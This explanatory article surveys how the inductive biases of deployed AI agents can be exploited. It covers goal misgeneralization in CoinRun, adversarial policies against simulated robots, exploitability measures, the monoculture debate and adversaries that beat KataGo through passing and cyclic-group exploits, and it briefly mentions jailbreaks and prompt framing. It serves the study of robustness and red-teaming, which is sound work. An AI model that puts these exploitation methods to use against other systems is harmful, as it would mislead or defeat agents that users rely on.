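# Exploiting the known inductive biases of widely deployed AI agents

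## What an inductive bias is and how exploitability is measured

An AI system that learns from examples also has to handle cases the examples did not cover. What it does in those cases depends partly on the examples and partly on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. These biases produce regular patterns in the system's behavior, and someone who knows the patterns can set up situations in which they lead to a mistake. The concern is greatest for *agents*, AI systems that choose actions in an environment, such as a game program, a shopping assistant or a self-driving car. Research on the problem began in the late 2010s with agents in video games and simulated sports. Researchers still disagree about whether more capable agents lose these weaknesses, and about whether one exploit works on every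 copy of a widely used system.

The term "inductive bias" comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Without a bias, a learner could only repeat its examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner's inductive bias as the set of functions it tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. The paper connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning method beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data. A bias therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others, and an adversary looks for problems where it hurts.

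If f(3) is 6, f(4) could be 6, 7 or 8, depending on whether f always returns 6, adds three or doubles. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) tested which rule neural networks learn when a single example fits several. They trained several kinds of network on one example, a string of 40 a's that maps to a string of 40 b's, and then tested them on strings of 30 to 50 a's. They repeated the training 100 times from different random starts. LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, learned to count, returning exactly as many b's as there were a's in at least 99 of the 100 runs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and convolutional networks, which scan for local patterns, wrote 40 b's whatever the input in more than 90% of runs. The preference also depended on the example. When the training example had 10 a's instead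 of 40, no LSTM run learned to count perfectly.

### Where biases come from

The architecture made the difference in that experiment, since the data and training procedure were the same for all. Much smaller architectural changes matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small transformers and varied only the activation functions, the simple curves a network applies to its internal signals. Curves tuned on ordinary English also helped with computer code, while curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on both. The models had at most 120 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the effect may shrink in large ones. Teney and colleagues also point out that the leading language models have remarkably similar architectures, which suggests that rival products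 share this part of their bias.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, adds its own bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared ordinarily trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. It found that the optimizer's bias was essential when data were scarce, and that the architecture mattered more as the amount of data grew.

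Two rules can also fit the training data equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. It had learned to move right, which in training always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

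"Move right" is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that an agent's behavior follows, usually right on familiar cases and wrong on some rare ones. An inductive bias normally appears in behavior as a heuristic, and a high score on familiar cases can hide it completely. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas instead of Newton's law. Their model trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right, which was all its original training required.

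Language models have a further bias because they are trained to predict the next word of a text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that such models should do better when the correct answer is a common string of words or digits, even when frequency should be irrelevant to the task. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, showed the same bias. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (2024) reports that its accuracy at decoding simple ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both models are old and their error rates are out of date,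 but the method is still of interest because researchers predicted where the errors would fall using only their knowledge of how developers train such models.

Developers usually start with a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's biases. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models that shared only fine-tuning data, and chance variation between training runs had a small effect. An assistant that a company builds on a public base model therefore probably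 keeps much of that model's pattern of bias.

### What an adversary can learn and what it can change

The *victim* is the fixed, deployed agent that an adversary tries to exploit. Its weights normally stay unchanged after release. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) observes that standard practice in safety-critical work is to "validate a model and then freeze it", so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. Freezing also leaves existing mistakes in place. An outsider can often query the victim as many times as their time and money allow. Copies of the victim also behave alike, so what an adversary learns from a copy on their own machine applies to copies that serve other people. Providers can limit queries, and they sometimes replace their models, which puts some limit on how long an adversary's knowledge stays useful.

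A language model's choices can be predictable even though it picks its words partly at random. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave four models logic puzzles with several correct solutions and ran each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent answer made up 58 to 72% of its valid ones, where uniform choice would have produced about 26%. Pairs of the three main models had the same most frequent answer on 63 to 81% of the puzzles, against roughly 30% by chance. Hou and Tang also fixed a rule in advance for predicting this answer: fill in the item with the fewest possibilities first, try values in their stated order, and stop at the first complete solution. On new puzzles, the rule correctly predicted the three main models' most frequent answers 63 to 69% of the time, against 21% for a random guess. When the order of the values was reversed,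 the share of the solution that the rule now predicted rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Hou and Tang therefore steered the choice by rewording the question, without changing the model, though this exploited nothing because all of these solutions were correct.

How much an adversary can find out depends on its access:

- **Weights.** With the network itself in hand, which researchers call white-box access, one can calculate which small change to an input will disturb the output most. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) did this to agents that play Atari video games.
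- **Queries.** Here the adversary supplies inputs and watches what comes out. Gleave and colleagues let theirs see only the victim's actions (black-box access). Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, allowed somewhat more: their adversaries could run the victim's network on any board position but could not read its weights. They call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the victim has it.
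- **A similar system only.** The adversary practices on a stand-in and hopes for *transfer*, the success of an exploit against a system other than the one on which the adversary found it.

Adversaries also differ in what they can change. In a game, a negotiation or traffic, an adversary may control an opponent's moves. It may instead control the environment or the task, as when somebody moves the coin in CoinRun with no opponent present. Against a language model, the adversary often changes the text that the model reads. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, a model may prefer a medical treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" to the same treatment described as having a "10% mortality rate". Jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, also work through text.

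### Adversarial policies

Early attacks on game-playing agents altered the image that the agent received. Gleave and colleagues objected that an attacker can rarely do this outside the laboratory. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a robot car but cannot add noise to its camera's pixels. The researchers therefore asked whether an attacker could do the damage through behavior alone. They called this kind of behavior an *adversarial policy*, meaning a way of acting that is open to any ordinary participant and chosen to make a particular victim do badly.

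Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in matches against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million timesteps. In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. This made the runner part of the environment, so the blocker faced an ordinary one-player task that it could learn by trial and error with a reward for winning. After 20 million timesteps, under 3% of the victim's training, the new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position without ever standing up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

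To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent's position. The blinded runner did worse against normal blockers, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But it won 99% of games against the adversary, so it had been losing because it could see the adversary. Strangeness alone does not explain the losses, because blockers that flailed at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. However, in simulated sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three human-shaped victims.

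### Exploitability

A win rate proves that a weakness exists. For its size, game theory offers *exploitability*: how much more the best possible opponent gains against an agent than it would gain against perfect play. The definition is cleanest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u(σ, π) be the opponent's average gain when it plays strategy σ against a victim with strategy π, and let v* be the value of the game, meaning what the opponent gains when both sides play perfectly. Then

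exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*.

The σ that reaches the maximum is the *best response* to π. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this quantity over the two player positions, which gives the same number when the game is symmetric and the same policy plays both positions.

Rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, has a value of 0 because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose a victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

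| Opponent always plays | Average gain per round |
|---|---|
| Paper | ½(+1) + ¼(0) + ¼(−1) = +0.25 |
| Rock | ½(0) + ¼(−1) + ¼(+1) = 0 |
| Scissors | ½(−1) + ¼(+1) + ¼(0) = −0.25 |

A mixture of moves earns a weighted average of these figures, so it cannot beat +0.25. The best response is to play paper every time, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. A perfect player, who mixes all three moves equally, averages zero against this victim. Matches against strong, conventional opponents can therefore miss a weakness that a specialist would find.

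Checking every reply takes a minute in a game with three moves, but Go has around 10^170 possible positions, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go program. Researchers instead train an adversary and report how much it gains, which is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. In the example above, an adversary that had learned to play paper half the time and rock the other half would earn 0.125, which is only half the victim's true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained adversaries in games where they could calculate the true figure, and the adversaries recovered between 69% and nearly all of it. In chess, their adversary beat an early version of a program but no later one. They suspect that it won no games at first against the later versions, and so had nothing to learn from. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

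Even an exact exploitability value doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to exploit an agent. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since the best opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs. Outside zero-sum games, exploitability no longer has a clear meaning. Gleave and colleagues remark that even the best driving policy may be exploitable, because it must rely on some cooperation from others.

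Beating the victim also does not prove that the adversary has found a weakness, since a player who was simply better at the game would win too. Wang and colleagues separate the two cases by looking for *non-transitivity*, a circle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rock-paper-scissors victim is part of such a circle. Always-paper gains 0.25 a round from the victim, the victim gains 0.25 a round from always-scissors, and always-scissors beats always-paper every time. Always-paper is therefore no better a player in general, and it gains because this victim favours rock. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, where an adversary beat a superhuman program but lost to a human amateur. In a related result from the robots, the runner that could see did better than the blinded one against normal opponents but far worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues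 concluded that developers should be wary of self-play, because it relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its predecessors is better all round.

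## The main views and the points on which they part

The first dispute is over whether greater ability removes exploitable weaknesses, and it centers on the assumption that a policy which beats its predecessors is better in every respect. The second is over whether running the same system everywhere makes the remaining weaknesses more harmful. A position on one does not settle the other. For instance, someone may believe that weaknesses never disappear completely and still prefer a single, closely watched system to a variety of them.

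### Greater ability removes the weaknesses

The case for this view starts from the mathematical result that some idealized forms of self-play provably approach perfect play, which in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper if the opponent has mostly played rock, and scissors once paper has become common. Over time, each move's average share approaches a third. Wang and colleagues add that, in practice, self-play tends to find the easy exploits during training, which leaves the finished program immune to them.

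The result does not cover the simplest kind of self-play, in which a program trains only against its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without improving overall. The guarantee therefore fails in non-transitive games unless the learner also trains against older or different strategies. It also assumes an exact best response in every round, which is infeasible to compute in Go.

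Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that non-transitivity matters less as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height stands for general strength and whose width stands for the amount of non-transitivity at that strength. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in circles, and narrow at the upper end, where the stronger player usually wins whatever the style. If this is right, a strong enough program will face few of these circles.

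The middle is certainly wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player first places stones on its own half of the board as a code for its strategy, and the two then play towards a result fixed in advance for that pair. Either player can resign at any time, so any result remains possible. These strategies are poor and no human would use them, so the proof does not establish what happens among strong players.

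The evidence for the narrow upper end is experimental. The researchers created about 1,000 players for each of several games by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, then had them compete and grouped them into clusters of similar strength. In games that people play for enjoyment, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, but in Blotto, a game that theorists use, they kept growing. The researchers also simulated learning against a stock of past opponents. Learning cycled when the stock was small, but above a critical size it reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

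This study used Go on a 3×3 board instead of the standard 19×19. Its sampled Go players used general-purpose search, and none had trained to beat a particular victim, as an adversary does. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce highly exploitable strategies. They mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that non-transitivity may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people.

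A separate argument is that more thinking catches errors. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches by playing out those moves and evaluating the resulting positions. Its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that this search shows whether the network misjudged the position at first. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected, so an error that search corrects often should eventually vanish from the network's first guesses. Wang and colleagues accept that simulating alternatives and self-reflection can make AI systems more robust, and the same hope applies to language models that reason at length before they answer. But search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and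 if the network misjudges those as well, searching further may only confirm the mistake.

### Greater ability leaves rare cases open

Wang and colleagues conclude from their work on KataGo that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness requires separate work. They distinguish average-case performance, which is how well a system does in normal situations, from worst-case performance, which is how well it does in its least favorable situation. If a program makes a losing mistake in a position that arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games, the mistake lowers its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Neither its rating nor further training on ordinary games will reveal much about the mistake. But an opponent who can create the position in nine games out of ten will win those games.

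"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" uses Go because it was expected to be a hard case for an attacker. Opponents in Go always try to win, so a program's ordinary results should already reflect how well it withstands hostile play. Yet KataGo, which easily beats amateurs, lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. Under the spinning-top model, such cycles should be rare at KataGo's level of skill.

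A weaker form of the spinning-top hypothesis can still hold. In the general version, Czarnecki and colleagues claim only that a stronger cluster of strategies does better as a whole than a weaker one, so a single weak strategy may still beat a single strong one. But a company normally deploys one program, not a cluster, and an adversary needs only one strategy that beats it. The weaker form therefore gives little reason to think a deployed agent is safe from exploitation.

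Wu's account of KataGo shows how a good heuristic leaves such an opening. In Go, stones of one color that touch form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes, is normally safe. But some eyes are false, meaning the opponent can break them. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for a *cyclic group*, which loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false keep the whole group safe.

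Cyclic shapes are very rare in KataGo's training games. According to Wu, the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges cyclic ones, although nobody is entirely sure why networks tend to make this mistake. He and others have since added cyclic positions to the training data by hand, and KataGo now judges the vast majority of them correctly. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved: "There are just too many corner cases." When two groups race to capture each other, for example, the outcome depends on how many empty points each has, which of these they share, how large their eyes are and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Each factor multiplies the number of cases, and an adversary may still find a combination that training has missed.

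Wu contrasts this with human players, who can often grasp the two-headed dragon after a few examples. His argument is about how networks like KataGo's learn, and it would be much weaker for a system that learned concepts as quickly as people do. A supporter of the first view can therefore accept his account of KataGo and still expect a different kind of ability to remove these weaknesses.

### Uniformity multiplies the harm

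*Homogeneous deployment*, or monoculture, means that many people or organizations use the same model or closely related ones. Security researchers were debating the equivalent problem in ordinary software two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Windows then accounted for 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. The trade association that published the report had already raised this danger during the antitrust case against Microsoft.

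The argument depends on the difference between random faults and attacks that spread. A backup generator helps if the main one breaks down by chance, but a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can infect both a computer and its backup if they share the same flaw. Geer and colleagues cite the Nimda and Slammer worms, which spread so fast because the next computer was very likely to be running the software they attacked. They think the only protection against this kind of failure is to use more than one kind of system.

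The same worry now applies to agents built on language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It considers organizations that run several agents together, where an agent assigned to check another's work would be of little use if both misread the same document.

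Geer's argument depends on an attacker, or at least a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that uniformity can do harm without either. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, whose true value they don't know. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators err independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

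Write U_A for the expected value of the person hired by the firm that goes first if it uses the algorithm, and U_H if it uses a human. For the firm that goes second, U_AH is the expected value when its rival used the algorithm and it uses a human itself, and U_AA and U_HH follow the same pattern. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the algorithm is only as accurate as a human. The firm that goes first does equally well with either. The second firm does better with a human if its rival used the algorithm, because the algorithm can offer it only the runner-up from a ranking whose first choice has gone. This step needs a condition: when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either must be worth more on average than the second choice.
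2. Now make the algorithm gradually more accurate. At some point the extra accuracy exactly compensates for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two. At that point U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.
3. The left side of this equation is also the total value that the two firms obtain when both use the algorithm. If both used humans, the total would be U_H + U_HH. This is larger, provided that a second condition holds: the second firm must do better when its rival chooses less accurately and so more often leaves a good candidate behind.
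4. Make the algorithm very slightly better still. Each firm now strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total remains lower than it would be with two humans.

A small example shows the resulting trap. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely to come from a human and 2.2 times less likely to come from the algorithm. A firm can then expect to hire someone of the following value, averaged over going first and going second:

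| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 1.239 instead of the 1.241 that two humans would have given them. This loss is tiny, but Kleinberg and Raghavan describe another case in which it is about 4%. They also find cases with no loss. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and an algorithm that is accurate enough leaves both firms better off than two humans would.

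The main lesson for widely deployed agents is that variety may not arise by itself, since each user can have a good reason to choose the same system as everyone else. The size of the loss applies less well to these agents because it comes from two firms competing for the same candidates. People who use the same assistant to book a hotel or buy a toaster mostly do not compete this way.

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could become. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that if each firm chooses the source of advice that is best for itself, the total value is at least half that of the best possible assignment of sources, for any number of firms and sources. Either at least half the value in the best assignment comes from people whom an earlier firm hires anyway when firms choose selfishly, or at least half comes from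 people who are still available to the firm that wants them. In the first case, the selfish outcome already includes that value. In the second, firms could obtain it by switching sources, so an outcome in which no firm wants to switch must be worth at least that much.

The bound assumes, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without any such assumption, the loss has no limit. An adversary who has learned how to raise a bad candidate above a good one in a shared ranking breaks this assumption, so the bound is much less reassuring about exploitation than about honest errors.

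### Uniformity is harmless or useful

Raghavan has also co-written a defense of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to it, mainly in hiring, and concludes that none is decisive.

The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm excludes people, because an applicant it rejects at one firm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. With a shared algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top choice at the next, while with varied algorithms, an applicant can miss out even if every algorithm ranks them second. The reply depends on scarcity, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge with the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Exploits are like film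 awards in this respect, because a seller who misleads one person's shopping agent can mislead the next person's just as easily.

Hedden and Raghavan next consider two opposite complaints about agency, meaning people's power to affect their own results. The first is that monoculture gives people too little agency. If a central platform scores an applicant once and passes the score to every firm, the applicant cannot learn from a rejection and do better next time. They answer that a reasonable algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They add that some of the agency people have under varied algorithms is undesirable. For example, applicants can improve their chances by sending more applications, and wealthier people can usually send more.

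The opposite objection is that monoculture gives people too much agency of the wrong kind, because it rewards gaming, which means raising one's score without becoming any better. Of the three objections, this is the closest to exploitation by an adversary. Hedden and Raghavan cite an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming is most rewarding when people face a single evaluation. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to an applicant's score on one algorithm and nothing on any other, while the same effort spent on real improvement adds 2 points on all of them. If every firm uses that one algorithm, the trick raises the applicant's score five times as much as real improvement does.

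Hedden and Raghavan reply that varied algorithms may also encourage gaming, since an applicant can pick one firm and learn what its algorithm rewards. They add that *ensembling*, which means combining many algorithms into one, can protect a monoculture from gaming. If ten algorithms each score an applicant and firms use the average, the trick above adds only 1 point, while real improvement adds 2.

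The first reply is true, but an applicant who games one firm's algorithm gains an advantage only at that firm. The second reply works only if the trick fails on most of the ten algorithms. If they all share the weakness, the average rises by the full 10 points. Whether an ensemble resists gaming therefore depends on how far different systems share weaknesses, and the argument about hiring cannot show how far they do.

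Hedden and Raghavan find the remaining objection, which is about information, more persuasive. Independent algorithms make different errors, so a group of them can pick better candidates than any one alone. They also explore more. If a good option does badly at first under a shared system, nobody may ever try it again, whereas one of several separate systems might. Hedden and Raghavan prove that in a simple model with two options of unknown quality, separate groups of learners identify the better one more often in the long run. They again suggest ensembling. In simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, followed closely by separate algorithms and then by an ordinary shared one. They admit that collecting so many independent estimates may be impractical, and that real systems often make similar errors already, so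 variety may help less than its supporters assume.

A more direct advantage of uniformity is that one system is easier to inspect and repair than many. Hedden and Raghavan expect discrimination to be easier to detect when every outcome depends on a single ranking. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 warning about Microsoft, later made a similar argument about software. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) still calls monoculture dangerous but lists three flaws in the original argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, and one system that experts have secured is safer than two that non-experts have set up. Third, two or three alternatives provide little variety compared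 with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers from blight.

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. In a report on a workshop about the plan, Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks take advantage of mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can design one careful setup for everyone.
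- Technology attacks use flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, since every machine has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and move to others that trust it. Variety makes these worse, because an attacker can look for the weakest of many different machines.

The report recommends using uniform software while automatically varying its low-level details, such as where each copy stores data in memory. An attack designed for one copy will then probably crash another instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise call monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

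Exploiting an agent's inductive bias most resembles a technology attack, because the flaw is in the model and every copy has it. Technology attacks are the one kind that even these defenders of uniformity say get worse when everyone runs the same system. Their remedy is harder to apply to neural networks. Moving data around in memory doesn't change a program's correct behavior, but varying how a network generalizes may make some copies worse at their job. Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software, where a company can fix a known flaw and send the correction to every customer. Wu's experience with KataGo suggests that retraining corrects most cases of a mistake but misses some.

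### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact:

- Does more skill or deeper search remove blind spots, or does it only make them rarer in ordinary play? To support the first view, a stronger program would have to hold out against an adversary trained specifically against it, and not just against one designed for its predecessor.
- Is it enough to know the rule by which an agent learns? If so, someone could build a misleading game or task without ever querying the agent, and limits on queries would give little protection.
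- Do agents based on language models follow rules that other people can use? Predictable choices are not sufficient for this. The adversary must also be able to shift them towards an option that is worse for the user.
- Do different systems share weaknesses? Copies of one model do by construction, so the open question is about rival products and models that developers have adapted from a common base. If these fail in the same way, switching between them achieves little, and so does combining them in an ensemble.
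- Does sharing a system increase the total harm, or does it only concentrate it? Suppose an exploit has a one in ten chance of working on any given system. Among a million people, it will reach 100,000 on average whether they all use one system or divide equally among ten independent ones. But the chance that it reaches all of them is one in ten with a single system and one in ten billion with ten. The average would rise as well if a larger prize attracted more attackers, and fall if a shared system received better protection.
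- Do defenses generalize? Training on known exploits can stop those exploits and still leave an agent open to an *adaptive adversary*, one who studies the defense and then searches for a new exploit against it.

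## Whether superhuman skill and deeper search protect Go programs

Go is a good test of whether skill removes blind spots, because its programs are far better than any human and researchers can vary how much the programs search. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a group is captured and removed when the opponent fills all its *liberties*, the empty points directly next to it. Players generally may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless it captures something. A group with two eyes is therefore safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer usually dies.

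A player may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that border only its own stones.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Without search, KataGo plays a move that its neural network suggests. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is about as strong as the top 100 players in Europe.

Search makes the program much stronger. Starting from the current position, KataGo follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. It then repeats the process from the current position, spending most of its effort on the lines that look best so far. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of *visits*. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of research on Go programs,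 explains that more visits generally mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best humans. For a later network, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold of superhuman play at only 64 visits.

### How the researchers trained an adversary

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time, which had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. A GPU-day is one day of work by one standard graphics processor. They froze this network and trained a new program to beat it.

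In self-play, a program plays both sides and learns from the moves of both. The adversary instead played against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this *victim-play*.

The adversary also searched ahead, which required predicting KataGo's replies. A Go program normally predicts replies as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does, which would have been badly wrong here. The researchers therefore took the predicted replies from KataGo's own network, so they needed to be able to run that network on any position. For the most part, they ignored KataGo's search and treated its replies as if they came straight from the network. Simulating the search exactly was possible but would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

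They started the adversary from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. But a random player loses every game to a strong one, so it learns nothing if it trains only on results. They addressed this in two ways. First, the adversary played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then versions with more and more search. Second, it trained on side tasks borrowed from KataGo, such as predicting which player would own each point at the end, which it could learn even from games it lost. Gradually strengthening the opponent addresses the problem that Timbers and colleagues suspected in chess, where their adversary may have had no wins to learn from.

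### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training. It took one corner of the board and left some stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

The exploit depends on the scoring rules. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were designed for computers and count every stone on the board at the end. Suppose KataGo has enclosed 100 empty points with one hopeless enemy stone among them. Those points border both colors, so they count for neither side until KataGo captures the stone. KataGo made a real mistake, because it had trained under these exact rules and could have avoided the loss by playing on. A Go player could still fairly call the exploit a technicality, since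 human players would normally agree that the stone was dead and remove it.

The adversary's win rate with this exploit fell to 15% when KataGo examined just eight positions per move, but recovered to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. The modified version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

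### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the version with the passing rule, and the new adversary found a very different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a long chain of stones around one of the adversary's groups until the chain closes into a loop, called a cyclic group. KataGo then fails to defend the loop, and the adversary captures all of it, which is usually too large a loss to recover from. This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

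The cyclic exploit works just as well against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary, which used 600 visits itself, had these results against that version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule, KataGo lost all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits.

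More search clearly helped KataGo, but not by much. Chance can't explain the drop from 97.3%, though it could explain the gap between 82% and 72%, since the last two rows rest on 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to improve robustness but will not produce a fully robust program by itself.

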